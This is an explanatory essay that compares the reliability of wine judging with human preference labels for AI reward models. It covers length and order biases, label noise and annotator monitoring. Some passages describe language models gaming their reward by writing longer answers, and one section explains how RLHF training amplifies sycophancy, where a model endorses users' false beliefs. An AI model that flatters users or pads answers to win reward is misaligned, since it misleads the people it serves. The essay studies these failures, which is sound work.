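Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that people preferred the longer answer in 55.7 per cent of comparisons in WebGPT, a question-answering dataset. Suppose two answers are equally good and each annotator independently picks the longer one that often. The longer answer will win a majority vote among nine annotators 64 per cent of the time, and among 101 annotators 88 per cent of the time. If their errors were purely random, it would win half the time however many people voted.

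A reward model can learn such a bias directly, because length, lists and confident phrases are in the text it reads. Singhal and colleagues trained one on the WebGPT choices and had it score sets of eight answers to the same question. Its scores correlated with length at 0.72, even though people's preference for longer answers had been slight. For most pairs in the training data, the reward model had only a weak preference between the two answers. Where it was confident, it usually favoured the longer one, including in most cases where it was confidently wrong.

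A slight preference for longer answers can have a large effect because training reinforces anything that raises the score. A 55.7 per cent preference corresponds to a score gap of only about 0.23 in the Bradley–Terry formula, but a language model can raise its score by that much on every answer by writing more. When Singhal and colleagues trained a language model against the WebGPT reward model, its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). When they compared answers of similar length, only 2 per cent of the gain in reward remained.

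One experiment replaced the reward model with a simple rule that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. AI judges standing in for human annotators preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for answers from a model trained with the full reward model. For this dataset, a rule based only on length did almost as well as a reward model trained on thousands of human choices. However, these were small models from 2023, and the AI judges may themselves favour length.

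## How judging text differs from tasting wine

An annotator can reread a sentence, look up a claim or run a piece of code, but a taster can do nothing comparable with a wine. The two tasks differ in seven ways that could affect how much to trust the results, and most of them favour text.

| Feature | Wine judge | Annotator | Likely effect on preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item | Changes in the glass and runs out | Stays the same | More reliable |
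| Arrangement | One after another | Usually side by side | More reliable |
| Fatigue | Alcohol and tannin build up | Attention fades | Probably more reliable |
| Form of judgment | Score | Choice | Slightly more reliable, if at all |
| Facts to check | Almost none | Often many | More accurate, if the annotator checks |
| Time needed | Similar for every wine | Grows with length | Less reliable for long answers |
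| Subject | Always wine | Almost anything | Less reliable outside the annotator's knowledge |

The first advantage of text is that it stays the same between readings, which removes the differences between pours that make wine scores vary. This advantage is probably modest, because participants in the memory study read the same words twice and still repeated only 68 per cent of their choices.

### Order effects in tasting

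Bodington cites Filipello's experiments from the 1950s as evidence that tasters favour early wines. To test this directly, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues gave 142 people in Ontario two to five glasses each and asked at the end which wine was their favourite (*Order in Choice: Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, 2009). Each person's glasses all held the same wine, so only position or chance could produce a pattern. Of the 32 people who tasted two glasses, 22 chose the first (69 per cent, margin of error about 16 points).

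With four or five glasses, the last one did well too. The researchers explain both results by saying that tasters compare each new wine with their memory of the current favourite, and the favourite wins 70 per cent of the time. The last of five wines has to win only one comparison, while the first has to win four, so the first wine's chance of being chosen is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent.

| Position | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
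|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two glasses | 70% | 30% | | | |
| Five glasses | 24% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 30% |

These figures are the rule's predictions. They fit the data better with the added assumption that a favourite that emerges late is harder to displace, which raises the figures for the middle wines and lowers the figure for the last.

The order of the glasses also influenced people who knew more about wine. In the longer series, knowledgeable tasters favoured both the first and the last glass, while the others favoured only the first. Mantonakis and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable tasters keep looking for a better wine and therefore consider each new glass seriously. With two or three glasses, knowledgeable tasters favoured the first even more strongly than the others did. These subgroups had at most 24 people each, so the details are uncertain.

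Studies of real-world tastings disagree about whether people favour the first or the last item. *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, 2018) analysed 136 tastings of seven whiskies at a shop in New Zealand and found that the last whisky received the highest ratings, even after allowing for the whiskies' age and strength. But the shop's manager chose the order and may have put the best whisky last, and the alcohol may have improved the tasters' mood by then. *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found that judges on the television show The Great British Bake Off favoured the first dish in a blind test.

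In *804 Tastes*, Bodington (2012) found no effect of a wine's position in the flight across nine tastings by experienced tasters. One possible reason is that tasters can often go back to an earlier glass, which makes the task more like comparing two texts on a screen.

### Order effects in comparing answers

Three collections of human judgments allow a similar check on AI answers. One is *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which added choices between answers to the HelpSteer2 collection. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6 per cent of tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent, with no clear winner in the rest. With roughly 9,000 tasks, chance cannot explain the gap. But stronger models may have written more of the second answers, and Wang and colleagues could not separate this from an effect of position.

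Even if position caused the whole gap, it would have changed the preferred answer from the first to the second in only about 2.6 per cent of tasks. In the two-glass test, it moved about 19 per cent of choices away from an even split. Part of this difference arises because the wines were identical, so tasters could tell them apart only by position.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, report that annotators comparing a sample of 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data chose the first answer 43 per cent of the time and the second 37 per cent. When the same annotators scored each answer separately at another time, 23 per cent of the first answers received the top mark, compared with 16 per cent of the second answers. The first answers were therefore probably better, so position may not have affected the annotators' choices.

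In a stronger test, *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) had native speakers of ten Indian languages compare answers from 30 models, then repeated a tenth of the comparisons with the two answers swapped. The verdict stayed the same more than 90 per cent of the time on average. Swapping the answers can therefore have changed at most about a tenth of the verdicts, and ordinary inconsistency must account for some of those changes.

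That figure says less about individual annotators. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority vote. If all three have the same stable preference and each picks the other answer by mistake with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each annotator is wrong 14 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The majority would then repeat its verdict in 90 per cent of cases, but a single annotator would repeat a choice in only 76 per cent. Many of the comparisons were also easy, because some models produced gibberish in these languages.

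The effect of order may be small because raters see both answers at once. When Broukhim and colleagues showed participants two replies one after the other, as at a tasting, they tended to favour the second.

### Fatigue and carryover

Judges in Hodgson's study tasted about 150 wines a day. According to Decanter's *What is the limit...?*, tasting and spitting out 20 samples is equivalent to drinking a 125-millilitre glass, so 150 wines would equal seven and a half glasses. The magazine aims for an average of no more than 85 wines a day at its own awards, with about eight minutes for each. At that pace, 85 wines would take more than 11 hours, so judges must spend less time on each when they taste that many.

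Each wine also affects the taste of the ones that follow. Red wine leaves a drying sensation called astringency, which lasts up to six minutes, according to *The fuzzy world of palate fatigue*. At the Sydney International Wine Competition, most judges have 30 seconds for a first taste, so they could try a dozen wines before the astringency from the first wears off. Bodington writes that some judges report being tempted to give a dry, acidic wine a higher score because it is refreshing after several sweeter, more alcoholic ones.

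This kind of carryover should matter less when annotators compare two answers. Annotators who have just read ten poor answers may feel generous towards the next pair, but they rate both answers more highly, so their preference doesn't change. Wines are scored separately, so the same generosity raises one wine's score and may earn it a medal.

The 2025 review *Trends and Directions of Preference Elicitation and Assessment in Food Science* lists tired senses, mental load and loss of motivation among the problems that too many samples cause at food competitions. Annotators of text avoid tired senses, but not mental load or loss of motivation. In the study of Indian languages, annotators took about five minutes per comparison. At that pace, an annotator would make 96 comparisons in eight hours. If both answers always reached the study's limit of 300 words, the annotator would read about 58,000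 words, the length of a short novel.

Fatigue could also produce a different kind of error when people judge text. It presumably makes a wine taster's scores more erratic, whereas a tired annotator may stop reading closely and go by length or layout instead. If many annotators do this, their labels share a bias.

### Choosing against scoring

Developers generally prefer choices to scores because two people can agree on which answer is better even if one of them gives higher marks to everything. The clearest evidence for this comes from art. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, including brush technique and composition. Five experts judged each of three kinds of painting. They marked every painting from 1 to 5 on each quality and also compared paintings in pairs.

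The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and used Kendall's W to measure how closely the rankings matched. W runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for marks. With five experts, the average correlation between two experts' rankings is (5W − 1)/4, or 0.74 for choices and 0.62 for marks.

The ranking by choices had an advantage because it used about 24 comparisons per painting, which lets random errors cancel out, while an expert's ranking by marks used only one mark per painting for each quality. Zhao and colleagues report that choices still did better when the number of judgments was equal, so the format itself seems to help. But a typical preference label comes from a single comparison, and this experiment does not show that one comparison is more reliable than two marks.

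The evidence from AI answers shows a smaller advantage or none:

| What people judged | Measure | Choosing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese paintings (Zhao and colleagues) | Kendall's W | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Answers in Indian languages (Watts and colleagues) | Kappa | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Anthropic's data, which answer is better (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | Weighted kappa | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Anthropic's data, strength of preference against marks out of five (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | Weighted kappa | 0.43 | 0.48 |

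Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students use both formats on the same answers and found no evidence that choosing gives better data. The third row is the fairest comparison, because it converts each annotator's two marks into a choice. A gap of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. Scoring may look better in the last row because the marks cover answers to many different requests. Those answers differ more in quality than two answers to the same request, so annotators can agree on them more easily.

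The two formats can also give different results for the same person. The students' choices matched the order of their own marks in 60 per cent of cases and contradicted it in 12 per cent. In the remaining 28 per cent, they preferred one answer in one format and rated the two equal in the other. Some of these mismatches must be ordinary inconsistency, since the students judged the answers at different times.

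Choosing between two answers reveals some differences that marks don't show. When two answers in HelpSteer2 had the same mark for helpfulness, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues report a higher weighted kappa for choices than for helpfulness marks, 0.88 against 0.79. But kappa for the choices was 0.49 before they kept just the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped pairs without a clear winner.

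Choices did not outperform marks in their training results either. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, a model trained on helpfulness marks scored 93.0 per cent. A model trained only on which answer was preferred scored 91.5 per cent, or 92.7 when training gave more weight to strong preferences. The best result, 94.1 per cent, came from a model trained first on marks and then on choices. A developer who can collect both would probably gain more by combining them than by picking the better format.

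### Facts that an annotator can check

A laboratory can measure a wine's sugar and alcohol, but not whether it deserved a gold medal. Many AI answers contain claims that are either true or false, which should give people judging text a large advantage, though its size depends on how often annotators find the errors.

Suppose two answers are equally good except that one contains a factual error. An annotator finds the error with probability d and then picks the other answer. An annotator who misses it picks at random. The share of correct choices is

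d + (1 − d)/2 = (1 + d)/2

If annotators find 90 per cent of errors and guess when they miss one, 95 per cent of their preference labels will be correct. If they find 20 per cent, only 60 per cent of the labels will be correct. The lower detection rate may be closer to ordinary practice. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers told to look facts up reported errors in ordinary answers about a fifth as often as the researchers did. If the faulty answer also sounds more confident, and annotators who miss the error favour it 60 per cent of the time, the share of correct labels falls from 60 to 52 per cent.

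A repeat test might not expose this problem, because someone who misses an error once will probably miss it again.

Comparing answers may even discourage checking. The annotators in Watts and colleagues' study also scored single answers, which included checking for invented information. They searched online to do this, which took longer. Most found comparisons easier, partly because they did not have to evaluate every aspect of an answer in detail. When they had marked both answers in a pair as containing invented information, they still picked a winner in 53 per cent of comparisons. That can be reasonable if one answer is much worse, but the preference label records only which answer won. HelpSteer2 partly addresses this by letting annotators say that neither answer is valid.

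### Reading time and knowledge of the subject

A sip takes about the same time whatever the wine, but reading time grows with the length of the text. At a typical speed of 240 words a minute, reading two 300-word answers takes two and a half minutes, while reading two 5,000-word reports takes more than 40, before any checking. An annotator paid a fixed amount per comparison therefore earns less per hour by reading long answers properly. Annotators in the study of Indian languages earned 10 rupees per item, but they were also asked to record a spoken reason for each choice, which makes it harder to choose without reading.

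The range of subjects also puts annotators at a disadvantage. A wine judge always judges wine, while an annotator may get a question about tax law followed by one about a kitchen tap. Annotators in the HelpSteer2 project could skip tasks that they felt unable to rate. Fewer than one pair in ten had under three usable judgments as a result of skipped tasks and answers marked as invalid. Skipping works as a safeguard only when annotators realise that they don't know enough.

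Even native speakers agreed less on questions about local culture than on other questions. When they compared answers, kappa was 0.50 on cultural questions, such as why film actors rarely rise in politics in Karnataka but do in neighbouring states, and 0.57 on health and finance. A native speaker may not know the answer to a cultural question, and some cultural questions may have several good answers.

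Knowledge probably helps annotators more than it helps wine judges, because annotators can use it to recognise false statements. But it may not make them agree more, as the psychiatrists' ratings showed, and the experiment with identical wines gives no reason to think it protects them from order effects.

### Which parts of an answer resemble wine

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a program that sorts job applications, and the chatbot replies with code, a friendly explanation and a warning against ranking applicants by age. Judging the code differs most from tasting wine, because a developer can run it on test cases and get the same result each time. There is little reason to ask annotators whether the code works, though they may still be useful for judging whether it is easy to read.

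Factual statements in the explanation are also either right or wrong, but an annotator who doesn't check them is judging how plausible they sound. If annotators lack the time, tools or knowledge to check, their preference labels may be no more accurate than wine scores.

The explanation's tone is the part most like wine. Whether it is friendly or too familiar depends on the reader, and no outside test can settle it. Comparing two versions side by side may help most with tone, because in the painting study, choosing tended to have a larger advantage over scoring for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. More annotators would also help, as long as they want roughly the same tone.

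The warning about age involves values, and as with wine, there is no laboratory test for it. Wine judges seem to disagree mainly because their scores are erratic, but two people may disagree about the warning because they hold different views on age discrimination, and each may give the same answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues' comparison of reworded requests showed, however, that not all such judgments are steady.

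A single preference label covers a reply's code, tone and values together. If an annotator chooses a reply for its friendly tone, the label also counts in favour of its code, even if the code doesn't run. Developers can avoid this by testing the code automatically and asking annotators separately about tone and values.

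## What inconsistent labels do to a reward model

A reward model learns from all the preference labels it receives, including choices the annotator would reverse on another day. The harm these choices do depends on how common they are, which pairs they affect and whether different annotators make the same mistakes.

### From a repeat rate to a flip rate

The memory study's repeat rate of 68 per cent fits a flip rate of 20 per cent, and the same conversion works for any repeat rate. If the flip rate is p and flips are independent, then

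repeat rate = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (1 − √(2 × repeat rate − 1)) / 2

The table applies the formula to the study's strong and slight preferences. It also shows how often a majority of three or five judgments would be wrong if all the judges had the same stable preference. Only the repeat rates come from the study.

| Preferences | Repeat rate | Flip rate | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
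|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 58.6% | 29% | 21% | 15% |
| All | 68.0% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Strong | 73.9% | 15% | 6% | 3% |

With only 75 repeated comparisons, the overall flip rate could be anywhere from 12 to 31 per cent.

The formula also assumes that annotators are equally likely to flip on every pair, but real flips cluster on close pairs. Suppose half the pairs are clear, with a flip rate of 5 per cent, and half are close, with a flip rate of 35 per cent. The average flip rate is still 20 per cent, but the repeat rate is about 73 per cent instead of 68. So a repeat rate of 68 per cent implies an average flip rate of at least 20 per cent. It could be as high as 32 per cent, if annotators chose at random on 64 per cent of pairs and made no mistakes on the rest.

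Majority votes also help less when flips are concentrated in some pairs. In the example with clear and close pairs, a majority vote of three judgments would reduce the error rate from 20 to 14 per cent, and a vote of five would reduce it to 12. The reduction isn't larger because most of the errors are on close pairs, where each extra judgment is also unreliable.

### The highest score a reward model can reach

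Even a perfect reward model would disagree with flipped labels, so if every pair had a 20 per cent chance of its label being flipped, the model would match 80 per cent of single preference labels.

The ceiling of about 85 per cent for strong preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* assumes that flips are equally likely on all pairs. If annotators chose at random on about half the pairs and never erred on the others, the ceiling would fall to the repeat rate of 73.9 per cent, and the researchers would be right to compare their model's 72.8 per cent with it. The true ceiling is probably between these two figures, so the model may have had a lot of room to improve or very little. The repeat rate for strong preferences also comes from only 46 comparisons, so the 85 per cent is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction.

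The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how often the model predicted the stable preference rather than the recorded choice. If it is right about the stable preference with probability a, it matches the recorded choice when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p

If a reward model agrees with 72.8 per cent of single preference labels, and 15.4 per cent of those labels have been flipped at random, its accuracy against the unflipped labels is about 83 per cent. A reward model can therefore be better than its measured accuracy. This holds only if the flips are random. If annotators share a bias and the model has learned it, the same test will overstate the model's accuracy.

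### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu measured the effect of wrong labels by randomly reversing 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of the preference labels in 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF. Wu then trained reward models of two sizes, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), at each level of reversal. The results are averages over five training runs for the smaller model and three for the larger. Wu tested all the models on the same 8,552 pairs, which kept their original labels.

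Wu measured accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gave the preferred answer the higher score, and the reward margin, the average amount by which the preferred answer's score exceeded the rejected one's. Swapping 16.3 per cent of the labels halved the margin in the smaller model, and swapping 32.6 per cent halved it in the larger one. Accuracy changed much less. In the smaller model it stayed above 61 per cent with up to 30 per cent of labels swapped, and fell to chance only at 50 per cent.

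The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this difference. If annotators prefer answer A with probability P and a share s of the labels is then swapped, the share of labels favouring A becomes

s + (1 − 2s)P

Suppose P is 90 per cent and s is 20 per cent. The labels now favour A 74 per cent of the time, and the best-fitting score gap drops by about half, from 2.2 to 1.05. A still scores higher, so a test that checks only which answer ranks first would show no change. The formula predicts that the gap will halve at 25 per cent swaps for pairs with a small gap, and at a lower swap rate for pairs with a larger one. The smaller model fits this prediction, but the larger one tolerated more swaps than the formula predicts, apparently because of something about its size or training.

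| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, smaller model | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 0.15 |

The model's verdicts changed more than the small falls in accuracy suggest. With 10 per cent of labels swapped, the smaller model disagreed with the version trained on unswapped labels on 11.3 per cent of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6 per cent of verdicts must have changed from right to wrong and 5 per cent from wrong to right. Some of these changes might occur between two models trained on the same labels, because training involves chance. With 30 per cent of labels swapped, the two versions disagreed on 20.4 per cent of pairs.

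Noise in the test labels also makes the damage look smaller. If 20 per cent of them are flipped, each point of measured accuracy corresponds to about 1.7 points of accuracy in predicting stable preferences, so the measured fall of 4.5 points would be a fall of 7.5.

Swapping labels made the model less confident but did not teach it the opposite preferences. The share of test pairs on which it was confident and correct fell from 39 per cent when no labels were swapped to almost zero when half were swapped, but the share on which it was confident and wrong did not rise.

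Scores followed length more closely as more labels were swapped, at least up to 30 per cent. A plausible reason is that length is a simple pattern visible in every pair, so a model can still learn it when noise hides subtler ones. At 50 per cent, the ordinary correlation fell to 0.15 because all the scores had shrunk towards zero, but the correlation between the rankings by score and by length reached 0.39. Labels swapped half the time contain no information, so this ordering presumably comes from the network's structure or initial weights rather than from annotators.

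These swaps came on top of errors already in the data. Wu puts the existing noise at 10 to 15 per cent, based on the 63 per cent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and annotators. If all of that disagreement were random error, and both groups made it equally often, the flip rate would be about 25 per cent, so Wu's lower estimate allows for some of the disagreement to come from differences in taste. On that estimate, the smaller model's margins halved when about 23 to 26 per cent of all labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 36 to 38 per cent. A developer whose annotators have a flip rate of 20 per cent may therefore already be close to the level at which the smaller model's margins halved.

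### Choosing the best of many answers

Developers can use a reward model without further training by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Wu tried this with 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the chosen answers with the undamaged reward model. When Wu also used the undamaged model to choose the answers, the average score rose by 0.335. The gain shrank as swaps increased, and at 50 per cent, choosing the highest-scoring answer was no better than picking one at random.

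The failure at 50 per cent was inevitable, because those labels contained no information about which answers people preferred. The gradual loss before that point is more informative. But the undamaged model had also learned from noisy labels, so the test measures how far the other models departed from it and does not directly measure how much worse people would find the answers.

For all the damaged models, the score of the top-ranked answer rose as the number of answers grew. This happens even with random scores, since the highest of 64 numbers is usually larger than the highest of four. A developer who tracked only these scores would wrongly conclude that the chosen answers were steadily improving.

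### Wrong labels on close pairs

Wu also selected 30 per cent of the labels to swap by margin, choosing either the clear pairs, with the largest margins, or the close pairs, with the smallest. Swapping the clear pairs left most of the smaller model's signal intact and changed 23 per cent of its verdicts. Swapping the close pairs changed 40 per cent, nearly as many as making all the labels random did (44 per cent).

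Wu's explanation is that close pairs supply much of what a reward model learns. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the size of the update from a preference label is proportional to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. Once the model correctly scores one answer 2 points above another, a correct label produces only 12 per cent of the maximum update, while a label on a pair with equal scores produces 50 per cent. Clear pairs therefore add little late in training.

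That explanation is incomplete, because a swapped label on a clear pair pushes the reward model in the wrong direction at 88 per cent of full strength. Based on the formula alone, such labels should do great damage. The correctly labelled pairs may have outweighed them, but the same pattern would have to appear in another dataset before developers could rely on it.

Wu's targeted test probably exaggerates what ordinary inconsistency does, because it reverses every label in the chosen group. That is more like a shared bias than a random error. When swaps are random, 70 per cent of the labels on close pairs stay as they were, and the model can learn from the majority. Real annotators are unlikely to reverse every label, since even people who tossed a coin on every close pair would get about half of them right.

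### Evidence for and against robustness

Other research also suggests that reward models stay accurate despite a fair amount of random error. Wu cites a 2024 study by Shen, Sharma and Qin in which reward models appeared robust when fewer than 30 to 40 per cent of labels were randomly flipped. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) on an 8-billion-parameter model, larger than either of Wu's. They used HelpSteer2, in which annotators record the strength of a preference on a seven-step scale with a tie in the middle, and replaced some of the labels with random steps on that scale.

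Three of the seven steps favour each answer and one favours neither, so a label drawn at random favours the wrong answer only about 43 per cent of the time. The second column uses that rate to convert the share of labels replaced into the share that are wrong. The last two columns show accuracy on two standard tests of reward models.

| Labels replaced | Pointing the wrong way (calculated) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
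|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Replacing half the labels with random ones lowered accuracy by nearly nine points on RewardBench, but by less than three on RM-Bench. On RewardBench's safety questions, accuracy fell from 89.7 to 87.8 per cent, while on its reasoning questions it fell from 80.4 to 61.9 per cent. Reasoning accuracy then rose to 72.4 per cent when 75 per cent of the labels were random, so chance must have moved some of these figures by several points.

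Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the model withstood what they call systematic noise, which moved a label one step up or down the scale. Both directions were equally likely, so the errors did not lean one way. A single step can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the model handles flipped labels or shared bias.

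Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *How Humans Help LLMs*. They cite work in which language models became clearly worse with more noise in their preference data, and reports of more than 20 per cent noise in many datasets. The two views are easier to reconcile if the reward model's accuracy is only part of what matters. Randomly flipped labels can shrink the gap between two answers' scores without changing their order, and later training uses both the order and the size of the gap.

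Bad labels can go unnoticed even in a widely used public dataset. According to Wu, UltraFeedback had a scoring bug, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. Someone found the bug months after the release by inspecting the data by hand. Models trained on the faulty version had evidently not performed badly enough for anyone to suspect a problem.

### Errors that annotators share

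More data reduces random error but makes a shared bias easier to learn. Suppose annotators choose the more confident of two equally good answers 55 per cent of the time. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 points, so a reward model could easily miss the pattern. With 10,000, it falls to one point, and the model can learn the bias precisely.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) compared random and systematic errors by adding them to the ratings of simulated annotators. The system combined the scores of several AI judges to predict human ratings. It still explained more than half of the variation in ratings when 30 per cent of the annotators had random errors, but less than 40 per cent when half of them had systematic errors. Because the share of affected annotators differed, these two results alone do not show how much worse systematic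 error is. One of the systematic errors was to rate everything up to two points too high or too low, which would not change which of two answers an annotator preferred.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes the stronger case against shared bias, showing mathematically how later training can enlarge a bias that the reward model has learned. The usual training objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Its ideal solution multiplies the language model's starting probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the push towards high scores, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

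Suppose a user states a false belief, and the language model initially endorses it in 30 per cent of its answers. If annotators prefer the endorsing answer 60 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry gap in its favour is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Assuming that all endorsing answers have the same advantage, the odds of endorsement become

new odds = old odds × e^(0.405β) = old odds × 1.5^β

Annotators preferred answers endorsing the false belief by only 60 to 40, but training raises the share of such answers from 30 per cent to 39 per cent when β is 1, 76 per cent when β is 5 and 96 per cent when β is 10.

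Random flips would weaken this effect without reversing it. With a flip rate of 20 per cent on top of the bias, annotators would choose the endorsing answer 56 per cent of the time, and the share at β = 5 would fall from 76 per cent to 59. Removing the random flips but not the bias would therefore make the model more sycophantic at the same strength of training.

Shapira and colleagues checked the theory on several models and datasets. Answers that agreed with the user scored higher on a considerable share of prompts, and the score gaps predicted which way behaviour changed. The effect is small when the language model almost never endorses the false belief to begin with, because there are few such answers to reinforce. The researchers also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing, but developers would still have to recognise when a user is wrong.

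The same reasoning applies to other biases, provided the reward model can detect the relevant feature in the text. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* extends it to changes in the annotators' state while they work. Surface cues are harder to isolate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined a dataset used to train all four reward models in the study, and compared a cue's effect on people with its effect on the models. The researchers suggest that people notice a cue more when an experiment isolates it than when it is one of many differences, as in training data.

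### Repeating pairs to monitor annotators

The most direct way to find a flip rate is to show annotators some pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, repeating 5 per cent of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

The suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per annotator is too few to judge one person accurately. With 20 repeats and a true repeat rate of 68 per cent, the margin of error is about 20 points, so a careful annotator could look like someone answering at random. Wine competitions have the same problem when they try to identify consistent judges from a few glasses. Pooling the project's 500 repeats would reduce the margin to about 4 points, which is enough to estimate an average flip rate and the corresponding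 ceiling.

Liu and colleagues compared repeated pairs with the more usual practice of having an expert check a sample. In their model, an annotator judges a pair carefully with some probability and otherwise picks at random. An expert check is poor at detecting carelessness when preferences differ. Suppose the annotator and the expert would each prefer the same answer 75 per cent of the time. They would agree on 62.5 per cent of pairs if the annotator was always careful, and on 60 per cent if the annotator was careful only 80 per cent of the time. On three of four real datasets, even an ideal expert who knew how the whole population would vote would need to check roughly 100 to 500 samples per annotator. For an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week, that is a tenth to a half of the week's work, and the company might as well pay the expert to label the pairs.

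Repeated pairs avoid this problem because annotators are compared only with themselves. If careful annotators repeat 90 per cent of their choices, an annotator who is careful 80 per cent of the time will repeat 82 per cent. About 200 repeats would be enough to tell the two apart, with a 5 per cent risk of mistaking either for the other.

This advantage depends on careful people being consistent, which Liu and colleagues consider a natural assumption, but the memory study gives reason to doubt it. If its participants were all careful and repeated only 68 per cent of their choices, annotators who were careful 80 per cent of the time would repeat 64.4 per cent. Telling the two groups apart would take about 1,900 repeats per person. Repeating pairs can help identify someone who clicks at random, but when the pairs are difficult, it is hard to distinguish careful annotators from slightly careless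 ones this way.

### Paying for consistency

A company could also tie pay to the results of such checks. Liu and colleagues analyse two simple contracts, a fixed bonus for passing a threshold and a payment that rises steadily with measured quality. They calculate how much the company loses under each because it can't directly observe the annotator's care. With the steady payment, ten times as many checks reduce the loss to about a tenth. With the threshold bonus, they reduce it only to slightly less than a third. No contract makes the loss shrink faster, as checks increase, than the steady payment does. These results come from a mathematical model of how annotators respond to pay, not from a trial with paid annotators.

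In the model, careless annotators choose at random, but annotators who are paid for consistency could instead always pick the longer answer. They would then repeat every choice without reading either text, and the company would pay its highest rates for labels that reflect only length. If many annotators found the same shortcut, a shared bias would replace random error. Developers could guard against this by adding some pairs in which the longer or neater answer is clearly wrong.

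### More annotators or more pairs

Having three people judge every pair reduces a 20 per cent error rate to about 10 per cent, if they share stable preferences. For the same money, a developer could collect single judgements on three times as many pairs.

A rough calculation favours labelling more pairs over collecting more judgments per pair. Flipping labels with probability p multiplies their signal by 1 − 2p, and detecting a signal half as strong takes four times as much data. The effective size of a dataset is therefore roughly the number of pairs multiplied by (1 − 2p)². If each judgment has a 0.2 probability of being flipped, this gives 10,800 for 30,000 pairs with one judgment each, and about 6,300 for 10,000 pairs with a majority vote of three. This helps to explain why most preference datasets have only one annotator per pair.

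The calculation assumes that new pairs are as useful as the old ones and that only random error matters. Extra annotators are more valuable in a test set, where wrong labels limit the measured accuracy of even a perfect model. Extra annotators also make it possible to find pairs on which people hold different views, which can't be done with only one judgment per pair, however many pairs are collected.

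### Removing doubtful pairs

The memory study dropped the "slightly better" pairs, which left 291 of 673 preferences. By the measure above, each slight preference contained about a third as much information as a strong one, but there were more of them, so together they held roughly 30 per cent of the total. The reward model's 72.8 per cent accuracy applies only to strong preferences, so it does not show that dropping the others improved the model.

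It may be better to keep the slight preferences and tell the model how strong each one was. A model that Afsharrad and colleagues trained to predict both the direction and strength of a preference made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for a model that treated all preferences alike. In the earlier HelpSteer2 experiments, giving strong preferences more weight also helped a little.

Developers can also search for bad labels automatically. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 methods for doing this on four datasets, including HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2. They trained language models directly on the cleaned pairs, without training a reward model first, and then used an existing reward model to score the answers. The most successful method used six existing reward models and flagged any pair where most of them scored the rejected answer higher. The table compares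 the average scores after removing the flagged pairs with those after reversing their labels.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Pairs removed | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs helped on all four datasets, while reversing labels helped on only one. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs the committee had rejected in HelpSteer2. Many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request to list products without any data about them. Both answers were then generic or invented, so reversing the label still left a bad answer marked as the better one. Some rejected pairs had correct labels, which reversal made wrong.

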